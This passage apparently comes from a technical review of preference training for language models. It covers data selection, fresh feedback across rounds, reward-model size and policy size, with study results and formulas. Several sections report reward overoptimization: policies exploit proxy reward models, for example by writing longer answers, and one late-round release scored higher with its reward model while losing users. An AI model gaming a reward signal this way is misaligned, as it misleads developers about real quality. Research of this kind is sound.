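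The two teams also used different measures. In the UltraFeedback experiment, better winners added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 1.1 on GSM8K and 0.9 on IFEval, though TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 6.1. Geng and colleagues averaged scores over many benchmarks, most of which test knowledge and reasoning. In the Olmo 3 comparison, better response models likewise raised AlpacaEval but not the average. Better winners therefore seem to help chat quality most, while a clear contrast between winner and loser matters more for the other skills.

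### Can 190,000 selected pairs beat 271,000?

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a smaller, selected dataset could beat the Tülu 3 mix. It compared five public DPO datasets, using an independent reward model to score every response. In four of the five datasets, the reward model's scores agreed with the preference labels on only 70% to 80% of pairs.

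The team first removed duplicates and kept pairs that had a well-written prompt, a preference label that matched the reward model's scores, and a fairly high score for the preferred response. This left 170,000 pairs. Llama 3.1 8B trained on them averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks, against 54.0 with the full Tülu 3 mix, but did worse on programming and exact instruction-following. Adding 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs raised the average to 55.4, and another 3,000 pairs, mostly reasoning tasks and requests for information, raised it to 56.0. The filters had removed too much of the data that some tasks needed, so quality scores alone were a poor guide to which pairs to keep.

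UltraMix, the final set of 190,000 pairs, gave all eight models tested (1 to 8 billion parameters) a higher average score than the Tülu 3 mix did, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The team adjusted its recipe after seeing benchmark results for two of the models, which could inflate their gains, but the other six also improved. The benchmarks use fixed answers or automatic checks, so the policies could not have gained just by learning to write responses that score well with the reward model that filtered the data.

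UltraMix draws on the other four datasets as well as the Tülu 3 mix, so it is not simply a subset of that mix. Its smaller size also shortened training. Almost all the models went through the data once with 128 pairs per update, which gave about 1,480 updates, compared with 2,120 for the Tülu 3 mix. If the longer run had passed its peak on some benchmarks, a random 190,000 pairs from the Tülu 3 mix might have helped too. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* gives better evidence that selection itself can help, because training on the best tenth of the prompts beat even the best checkpoint from training on the full dataset.

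Adding preference pairs on a subject does not always improve scores on that subject. When Olmo 3 increased the share of programming prompts, scores on programming benchmarks fell. The two responses to each prompt may not have differed in programming skill. Olmo 3 eventually compared nine hand-made mixes by experiment, and they beat random sampling.

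## Does fresh feedback on the current model restore the gains?

Most of the experiments so far used a set of preference comparisons fixed before training. As the policy changes, it starts to write answers unlike any that people or a reference judge have compared. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and train again. There is good evidence that this helps, but much less evidence that it can keep helping over repeated rounds.

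### Why old comparisons lose value

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of the SFT model's answers contain a worked example, and that half do after training. Among 1,000 pairs of answers from the SFT model, about 39 compare an answer that has a worked example with one that doesn't, but on average only 0.4 compare two answers that both have one. The reward model can learn from these pairs that worked examples are good, but not which ones are good. Among 1,000 pairs from the trained policy, about 250 would compare two answers with worked examples. The SFT model's pairs mostly teach the policy to include a worked example, which it has already learned to do.

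Data from Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger show how quickly this can happen. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) retrained a 70-billion-parameter reward model as new batches of comparisons arrived. The table shows the model's accuracy on comparisons of replies to recorded conversations, for each batch from late 2024.

| Latest batch in training | September | October | November | December |
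|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The reward model's accuracy was only 56% to 62% on batches it had not yet trained on, but rose above 72% once training included them. For comparisons that annotators made while chatting live, accuracy on future batches was 50% to 55%, close to guessing. The policy changed between batches, but so did users and product features. Training on later batches also added little to accuracy on the September batch, which suggests that comparisons from one period transfer poorly to both earlier and later periods.

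Fresh comparisons can also be harder to learn from, because the differences between answers become subtler as the answers improve. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that their final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons between answers from early models, 70% between answers chosen by best-of-N, and 67% between answers from RLHF policies.

### One round, step by step

Iterated RLHF repeats the whole procedure:

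1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt.
2. People, or a gold reward model standing in for them, choose the better answer.
3. The developer combines the new comparisons with some or all of the old ones.
4. A new reward model trains on the combined data.
5. The developer optimizes a policy against the new reward model, starting from the SFT model or from the latest policy.
6. The resulting policy writes the answers for the next round.

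Bai and colleagues worked this way in 2022, training a new policy in each round instead of continuing to train the last one. To keep the answers varied, they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once. Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model in 2023. It trained the third only on the best answers from the second, and the third became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

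Rounds can be much shorter than this. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes DPO training by $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. With $s = 1$, the latest policy generates every response, while offline DPO never refreshes the generating model.

An ordinary PPO run generates new responses but scores them with a reward model trained on old comparisons. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared PPO with DPO using the same preference data and prompts. PPO's average score was similar or slightly lower, and it took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO. New responses scored by an old reward model brought no advantage in this comparison, though the developers did little to tune PPO.

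### Four rounds with a gold judge

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the choices in steps 3 to 5. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy against 70-million-parameter reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and the gold scores. Each of the four rounds used comparisons on 1,000 prompts, followed by 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

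| Choice in each round | Options | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Latest round only; all rounds; a sample of fixed size from all rounds | All rounds |
| Reward for the policy | Newest reward model; mean or lowest score of all reward models so far; one model with their weights averaged | Little difference |
| Starting point of the policy | SFT model; latest policy; a point between the last round's start and end | SFT model |

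In the first round, gold reward collapsed once the policy was about 200 nats from the SFT model, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive at those distances with all three ways of combining comparisons, as long as the policy restarted from the SFT model. Using comparisons from all rounds gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

The setting that used only the latest comparisons is the most informative about freshness. Its reward model trained on the same number of comparisons in round four as in round one, yet gold reward was much better, so the improvement must have come from which answers the gold model compared. Using comparisons from all rounds did better still, but by round four the reward model had four times as much data. Wolf and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on four rounds' worth of comparisons between SFT answers,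 so we can't tell how much of that final result came from freshness and how much from volume.

Gold reward improved less with each round, and for most methods the gains were small after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round under all settings. Combining several reward models worked almost as well as using all the comparisons, but only when the reward models were larger.

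The reward model was easier to repair than the policy. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in round two and did not recover, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this failure to recover to the policy's falling entropy. Starting each round from a point between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement, but it did not match restarting from the SFT model and did not recover the runs that had overoptimized most. However, restarting means that each round must repeat the optimization done in earlier rounds.

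### Fresh and stale labels at equal numbers

Bai and colleagues ran the main early test with human judges. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings, each using about 44,000 comparisons. The first policy's comparisons all came from early models, while the second's were split evenly among early models, best-of-N and RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. However, the RLHF policies that wrote the newer answers had been trained on earlier labels, so producing the second dataset took more labeling than the 44,000 comparisons it contains. The two runs also used different prompts for policy training.

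Asghari and colleagues requested one comparison for each of 200,000 different prompts. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices and judged the final answers. Their offline method collected all the comparisons on answers from the starting model. Their periodic method changed the source of the answers after every 25,600 comparisons, each time retraining the reward model and policy from scratch on all the comparisons so far. The two methods were otherwise much the same, so this is the cleanest test of whether fresh feedback helps. The periodic method had a much higher win rate over the starting model for the same total number of labels.

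Updating both models after every 64 comparisons also did much better than offline training, and adding uncertainty-guided exploration to this method gave the tenfold reduction in labels described earlier. Part of that reduction may come from how the answers were selected, because the continuously updated methods sampled 16 answers per prompt and trained on the best and worst of them, while the offline method trained on random pairs.

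*Humanline* (2025) trained Gemma2-27B-Instruct with offline DPO on two datasets that had the same prompts but answers from different models, and compared the results with online DPO. It also tested a version of offline DPO that added a clipping rule and regularly updated the reference model.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, answers from Llama3-8B | 48.6 | 32.4 |
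| Offline, answers from Gemma2-9B | 56.6 | 45.2 |
| Online | 66.5 | 74.2 |
| Modified offline, answers from Llama3-8B | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| Modified offline, answers from Gemma2-9B | 67.5 | 61.4 |

Online DPO beat ordinary offline DPO by 10 to 18 points after correction for length. But the modified method matched online DPO without fresh answers, as long as the old answers came from a model in the same family. The one-point difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. Some of the loss from stale data may therefore come from the training method, and developers may be able to avoid that part of the loss without new labels.

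### Does the model have to write its own answers?

For DPO, an option that takes fewer resources is to include answers from the SFT model once, before training begins. *Tulu 3* compared three kinds of data on the same set of prompts. In the first, other models wrote both answers in each pair. In the second, the 8-billion-parameter SFT model wrote one of the two. The third combined these two kinds, with each model contributing equally. Including the SFT model's answers improved average performance over using only other models' answers. The final dataset includes both kinds. Its prompts reused from SFT gave 96,911 pairs written by other models and 19,444 that included an answer from the SFT model.

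*CroCo* (2026) repeated its multilingual training experiments, changing only the source of the answers. EuroLLM-9B beat its baseline in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers. When trained on answers from aya-3B, a smaller model, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. Training on aya-3B's answers did improve aya-3B itself in 11 of 14 settings, so poor answer quality may not fully explain EuroLLM-9B's weak gains.

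Better answers from a later policy do not fully substitute for fresh feedback on the current model. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) built offline datasets from policies at different stages of online training. Their results suggest that offline training benefits when the SFT model writes at least one answer in each pair. The policy starts out writing similar answers, so it can at least make a solid first improvement.

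Mixing sources can also create a shortcut. *AIR* (2025) used equal numbers of answers from the SFT model and from other models. Scores fell substantially when the SFT model wrote all the winners and other models wrote all the losers, or the reverse. The likely cause is the same as in the datasets built from a single pair of models.

The benefit may depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that a model's own answers help mostly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones. The AlpacaEval scores in *Humanline* suggest that they can help on open-ended tasks too, since most AlpacaEval requests are open-ended. Neither result establishes what would happen with other models and judges.

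Fresh prompts can matter too, in addition to fresh answers. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier models. In a test on real users, the newer prompts raised the amount of use among active users by 10.6% and the share of users active in a given period by 1.6%.

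It is less clear whether developers should choose carefully which fresh pairs to label. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, paid for labels only on prompts where several reward models disagreed, and let the reward models label the rest. With up to 30,000 paid labels, this method beat online DPO and two methods that explore more actively. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) fixed the prompts, the labeling budget and the amount of training, and found that careful selection had trouble beating random selection.

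### Can the rounds go on without a plateau?

Smaller gains in later rounds do not necessarily mean that fresh labels have stopped working. For a simplified form of DPO, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proved that the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per round if each round has enough comparisons:

$$\Delta_k = q^k\,\Delta_0$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the initial distance from the best achievable policy, $\Delta_k$ is the distance after $k$ rounds, and $q$ is below 1. If $q$ were 0.5, the first four rounds would cover 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% of the initial distance. This would look like diminishing returns after round three, as in the study by Wolf and colleagues, even though every round halved the remaining distance. But the remaining overoptimization suggests that their policy may instead have stopped well short of the best achievable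 one.

Meta's chat characters have a longer record, with eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025. Seven increased both measures of use, and one of the last, version 14, had the largest gain in the share of active users (8.8%). However, Meta also added image generation, changed the training algorithm and revised its instructions to annotators during this period. People can also use a chatbot more even if its answers haven't improved.

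The exception, version 12, shows that a policy can still overoptimize in a late round. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Active users used version 12 2.9% less than before. Nie and colleagues then tried to keep such win rates below 65%, which limits how far the policy can move in one round.

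In experiments by Asghari and colleagues, performance eventually collapsed despite fresh feedback after every 64 comparisons. Their update reinforces a response according to the estimated probability that it beats the other one, minus one half. If that probability is 70%, the two responses receive signals of +0.2 and −0.2. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse.

Their forecast for one million labels does not show that gains would continue either. They fitted the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels with

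$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. For any positive $b$, this curve keeps rising towards 100%, so the forecast assumes that there is no lower plateau.

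## How large must the reward model be relative to the policy?

A reward model scores every response the policy generates in training, so a larger one adds compute to every step. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion, about a thirtieth of its size. The smaller reward model saved compute, and Ouyang and colleagues had found that training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. For Llama 2, Meta used a reward model the same size as the policy and started it from a checkpoint of the chat model, so that both would contain the same information.

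A small reward model may be good enough, because judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. But training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates, and a small reward model may overrate more answers. Later experiments have used reward models from 1/400 of the policy's size to ten times its size.

### Gold reward rises on both sides of equal size

Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons each. The reward models therefore ranged from 1/400 to 2.5 times the size of the policy. With larger reward models, gold reward peaked at a higher value and at a greater KL divergence. Two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters did little better than chance, and the team left them out.

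The fitted PPO curve for gold reward is $d(a - b\log d)$. Increasing the reward model's size barely changed $a$, but each doubling lowered $b$ by roughly the same amount. The table uses invented values, with $a = 1$ and $b$ starting at 0.50 and falling by 0.05 per doubling.

| Doublings of reward-model size | $b$ | Gold reward at $d$ = 2.72 | Gold reward at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
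| 0 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.63 | 1.79 | 20.1 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.77 | 2.24 | 41.0 |

Each doubling of the reward model's size adds the same 0.14 if the policy always stops at the same distance, but adds more than the previous doubling if the policy continues to the new peak. A larger reward model therefore helps most when the developer also trains the policy for longer. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because $b$ would eventually reach zero.

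Gao and colleagues report that the trend does not change at the point where the reward model and the policy are the same size. However, a 3-billion-parameter proxy may share more of the 6-billion-parameter gold model's mistakes than a tiny one does, which would make large proxies look better than they are.

Wolf and colleagues studied iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters, or 0.17 and 0.39 times the policy's size. The larger reward model consistently led to higher gold reward over the four rounds. It helped most when the policy trained on the mean or the lowest score of all the reward models so far. It also helped when each round began with a policy partway between the previous round's initial and final policies, perhaps because these policies had overoptimized less in earlier rounds and had less to recover from.

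### Story judges with up to 14 billion parameters

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested larger models on creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and named the better one. The experiment had four steps:

1. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. This gold judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
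2. The gold judge labeled about 21,800 further pairs. The team used them to train Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.
3. Each judge supplied the preferences for online DPO. At each step the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts contradicted each other, the pair was of no use and the trainer dropped it.
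4. Every 10 steps, for about 460 steps, the team saved sample stories. The gold judge compared stories from different runs and stages, and the team turned the results into Elo ratings.

Elo ratings express win rates as points. A policy rated $g$ points above another should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-g/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons.

The team used SFT to train answer-only judges, which output a verdict directly, and GRPO to train thinking judges, which write out their reasoning first. The table shows the average rating of the five best checkpoints for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

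| Judge size | Ratio to policy | Answer-only judge | Thinking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1 | 1,467 | about 1,326 |
| 8 billion | 2 | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 14 billion | 3.5 | 1,630 | 1,437 |

Among answer-only judges, the 14-billion-parameter one gave a 163-point lead over the one the same size as the policy, equivalent to a win rate of about 72%. Extra capacity still helped when the judge was already larger than the policy. Among thinking judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did best.

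According to a formula fitted to all 16 runs in the main comparison, doubling the judge's size adds 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for thinking ones. But from 4 to 14 billion parameters, which is 1.8 doublings, the answer-only judges gained only about 90 points per doubling. The benefit may therefore shrink once the judge is larger than the policy, though Raychev and colleagues ran each setting once, and a difference of this size could be chance.

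The ratings also depend entirely on the gold judge. All the smaller judges were trained on its labels and came from the same model family, so the larger ones among them may simply have imitated it better. High ratings did not guarantee varied writing. When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained on the verdicts of an answer-only judge of the same size, its best checkpoint began 94% of its stories with the same line.

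### Gains on benchmarks are smaller

Hou and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter GLM4 policy with reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters, 1 and 3.6 times the policy's size, both trained on the same data. With PPO, the larger reward model raised the average over five benchmarks from 52.3 to 53.5 with four responses per prompt and from 53.0 to 53.6 with 16. These gains are small in absolute terms, but with four responses, the larger reward model increased RLHF's total gain over the SFT model from 1.6 points to 2.8.

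The average hides differences between subjects. The next table gives the change in score from using the larger reward model.

| Benchmark | 4 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| GPQA | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| GSM8K | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| MMLU | −0.6 | −1.7 |

Scores improved on all four reasoning benchmarks but fell slightly on general knowledge, which depends mostly on pretraining. The larger reward model helped more when the team used it to pick the best of several answers than when they trained a policy against it with PPO, so PPO achieved only part of the improvement the reward model made possible.

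On AlignBench, the test of chat quality, the result reversed, and the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model overfitted to noise in the preference labels.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite on chat in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade project. They trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and used each with the same 7-billion-parameter policy, so the reward model ranged from the same size as the policy to about 10 times larger. The largest reward model gave the best ArenaHard score with style control. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than the smallest, while programming scores differed by less than 1%.

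The smallest reward model was easy to exploit. The policy earned more reward by writing longer answers, and its ArenaHard score was much higher without style control than with it. With the largest reward model, response length stayed far more stable. This might explain the conflicting chat results. If GLM4's smaller reward model also encouraged a style that AlignBench's judge scores highly, the policy could score higher without giving better answers. Neither team tested this.

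The Nemotron comparison may exaggerate the importance of size, because every run used a recipe that suited the 72-billion-parameter reward model, with no KL penalty and no bounds on the rewards. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, stabilizing methods such as bounded rewards raised the ArenaHard score by about four points. With the largest reward model, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 90.0 with these methods and 91.0 without them. Using them might therefore have narrowed the gap between small and large reward models.

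### A small reward model can beat one ten times its size

Reward models of different sizes often differ in other ways, which can matter more than size. Dou and colleagues compared their POLAR reward models, which score an answer by its similarity to a reference answer, with a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model. They trained four policies with PPO and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks.

| Policy | Before RLHF | WorldPM, 72 billion | POLAR, 1.8 billion | POLAR, 7 billion |
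|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

Even the 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR model produced better policies in all four cases than WorldPM, which is 40 times larger. But the comparison is unequal because only POLAR received a reference answer during policy training. To measure how much this mattered, the team also trained ordinary reward models on POLAR's human rankings, and others that received the reference answer but skipped POLAR's first training stage. The policy in this test was InternLM3 8B.

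| Reward model | 1.8 billion | 7 billion | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.6 | 59.7 | 2.1 |
| With reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 | 1.3 |
| With reference answers and the first training stage | 62.6 | 63.2 | 0.6 |

The ordinary 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than WorldPM. Reference answers and the extra training stage together added 3.5 points at that size, while nearly quadrupling the ordinary model's size added 2.1. Size also mattered less as the reward model's other advantages grew, at least for this policy; with Llama 3.1, the larger POLAR model still led the smaller by 3.6 points. The reference answers alone did not produce the gain, since SFT on them left InternLM3's average at 56.4.

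The same experiments included two pairs of reward models from other developers. Averaged over the four policies, a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model beat the 7-billion-parameter version by about half a point, and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model beat the 8-billion-parameter one by the same amount. With Llama 3.1, however, the larger InternLM2 model did slightly worse. As with GLM4, roughly tripling the reward model's size added about a point or less on benchmarks.

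Even for accuracy, the choice of starting model can matter as much as its size. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in non-thinking mode, and it scored 91.7% on RewardBench. Another that they built from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 92.0%.

The story experiments show that training method matters too. At every size, thinking judges agreed with the gold judge on more of the held-out pairs, but answer-only judges produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge did at least as well as the 14-billion-parameter thinking judge. In a separate test of one thinking judge, accuracy on pairs rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

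The advantage of answer-only judges is less certain than these ratings suggest, because the gold judge was also an answer-only model. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the answer-only policy's story in only 42.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy counts how many pairs a reward model puts in the right order, but ordinary policy training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is slow if the scores of the policy's usual answers are too close together. They measured this with the reward variance at the start of training:

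$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big(r(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $r$ the reward model's score. The time $T$ that the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a given amount satisfies

$$T \ge C\,V^{-1/3}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the policy network. The same limit applies to proxy reward and gold reward.

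This is because training changes the probability of a response in proportion to both how often the policy writes it and how far its score is from the average. If all the common responses score close to the average, their probabilities barely change. Rare responses may score very differently, but they have little effect because the policy seldom writes them. The harder part of the proof shows that the updates cannot quickly become larger.

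For example, suppose a policy gives answers A and B about half the time each, and answer C once in a million times. A is the best answer and C is the worst.

| Answer | Gold reward | Accurate reward model | Inaccurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.98 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1.00 | 0 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly. The inaccurate one ranks C above B but gets the other two pairs right. Both give rewards that span the full range from −1 to 1. But the accurate model uses almost all of that range to separate C from the others, and C hardly ever appears, so the model's reward variance is about 0.0001, compared with about 1 for the inaccurate model.

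To improve, the policy has to replace B with A. The log of the odds of A over B initially grows at half the gap between their scores, which is 0.01 for the accurate model and 1 for the inaccurate one. The policy therefore learns 100 times faster from the inaccurate model, whose mistake about C does almost no harm. The theorem guarantees a smaller difference, since a variance 10,000 times lower raises its lower bound on training time by a factor of about 22.

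Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 100 would remove its disadvantage. GRPO does something similar when it divides by each group's standard deviation, since almost no group would contain C. Low variance should therefore be less of a problem for GRPO than for the plain algorithm in the theorem, although the division also enlarges gaps that are only noise. Low variance also can't explain the results for story judges, because online DPO uses only the judge's verdict, not a score.

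Razin and colleagues also proved that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves it arbitrarily slowly and an almost entirely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. It does not imply that accurate reward models usually train policies badly.

### Equal size, different results

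To test the theory, the team trained five reward models from the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy, so the ratio of reward model size to policy size was 1. The five differed only in the share of prompts for which the training pairs came from the policy. The rest of the pairs came from UltraFeedback, and a separate reward model supplied gold labels for every pair. The team also built an artificial reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave similar scores to different answers. The team put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

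| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial, perfectly accurate | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was trained with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others to the same prompt. Training on the artificial model raised gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For about the first two passes through the prompts, training on one of the proxies raised gold reward faster than training on gold reward directly. With longer training, gold reward under the proxies leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Variance thus affected how quickly the policy improved, and accuracy affected how long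 the improvement lasted.

After one pass, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy on both kinds of answer. These figures come from only six reward models, the five trained ones and the artificial one. Among the five trained ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rose together, so the evidence that variance is a separate cause comes mainly from the artificial model and the runs that used gold reward directly. The experiment does show that reward models of the same size can differ greatly in how much they improve the policy, depending on which answers they were trained on.

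In another experiment, Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on several policies. No reward model was best for every policy. The theory predicts this, because a reward model may separate one policy's usual answers well and another's badly. The largest reward model was also less accurate on RewardBench (74.5%) than two of the smaller ones (88.4% and 90.9%).

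### No particular ratio has good support

A reward model can improve a policy much larger than itself. The 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR model raised a 32-billion-parameter policy's score from 64.5 to 68.6, although it was only about 1/18 of the policy's size. With the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model, which is four times as large as POLAR, the same policy's score fell slightly, to 64.3. The policy's size is not an upper limit for the reward model either, since larger reward models still helped at 2.5, 3.5 and 10 times the policy's size.

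Most of these experiments also changed the reward model while keeping the policy fixed, so they cannot separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of reward model size. Raychev and colleagues did vary both sizes, and a formula that adds one fixed amount to the rating for each doubling of the judge and another for each doubling of the policy explained 95% of the variation in ratings. If that formula were right, a larger judge would help every policy equally and the ratio would be irrelevant. But every run had a 4-billion-parameter judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy or both, so we cannot tell from these data whether a large policy needs a large judge more than a small policy does.

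With the same data, model family and training method, a larger reward model usually gives a better policy, though the improvement is clearer in gold reward than on benchmarks. Across different families and methods, a reward model's size and its accuracy on a standard test are both poor predictors of policy quality. A more reliable way to choose a reward model is to do a short training run with the actual policy and score the result with something other than that reward model.

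## Do larger policies gain more from the same feedback?

Enlarging the reward model usually helps a policy of fixed size. Results conflict on whether a larger policy gains more from the same feedback. The larger policy nearly always ends up better, but it also starts out better, and which policy gains more can depend on how one measures the gain.

Early evidence suggested that larger models gain more from RLHF. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that RLHF lowered small models' scores on many standard language benchmarks, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored as well as before or better. But Gao and colleagues note that the Anthropic team enlarged the reward model along with the policy. The larger policies may have gained more because they had better feedback.

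### Smaller gains against a fixed reward model

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model to isolate the effect of policy size. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward but gained less before that reward peaked. The difference was clearest with best-of-N. A proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

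Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, although the team had expected the larger one to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which indicates how far a policy has exploited the proxy, was also nearly the same. The larger policy moved less far from its starting point in the same number of steps.

One possible reason is that the KL-penalized objective only tilts the reference model towards high-reward answers. A larger SFT model is a better starting point because it imitates the human demonstrations more accurately, but the reward tilts it in the same way. This explains the equal overoptimization better than the smaller gain. The gain could be smaller because a larger policy's answers vary less in quality. At a given KL divergence, the limit on the gain is proportional to $\sigma$, the standard deviation of gold reward among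 the starting policy's answers. With only two policy sizes, the experiment can't establish a trend.

Hou and colleagues tested much larger policies, from 9 to 200 billion parameters, with the same training strategy throughout. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain across MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA fell steadily from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. Gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters. They call this "inverse scaling", though nothing suggests that the larger policies ended up with lower scores.

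### DPO at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters

The Tülu 3 models show a similar pattern for DPO. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores before and after DPO at three model sizes. The table averages the ten benchmarks used at all three sizes. "Shortfall" is 100 minus the score before DPO.

| Policy | Average before DPO | Average gain | Share of shortfall removed | Gain on MATH | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 |
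|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 61.9 | +3.9 | 10% | +10.5 | +21.1 |
| 70 billion | 73.8 | +3.4 | 13% | +8.6 | +23.3 |
| 405 billion | 77.5 | +2.2 | 10% | −3.5 | +19.4 |

The average gain in points shrank as the policy grew, but the 70-billion-parameter policy gained the most as a share of the shortfall, with the other two about equal. Most of the average gain came from AlpacaEval at every size, and the largest policy got worse at MATH. The feedback differed between sizes, with the 8-billion-parameter policy training on 271,409 pairs and the 70-billion-parameter one on 334,302. Some tests also used a different number of worked examples for the largest policy.

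Another comparison from the same project seems to favor the larger policy. Training on the team's best data mix instead of UltraFeedback raised the average score by 3.3 points at 70 billion parameters but only 1.8 at 8 billion. Lambert and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback suited the larger policy poorly because weaker models had written most of the dataset's responses.

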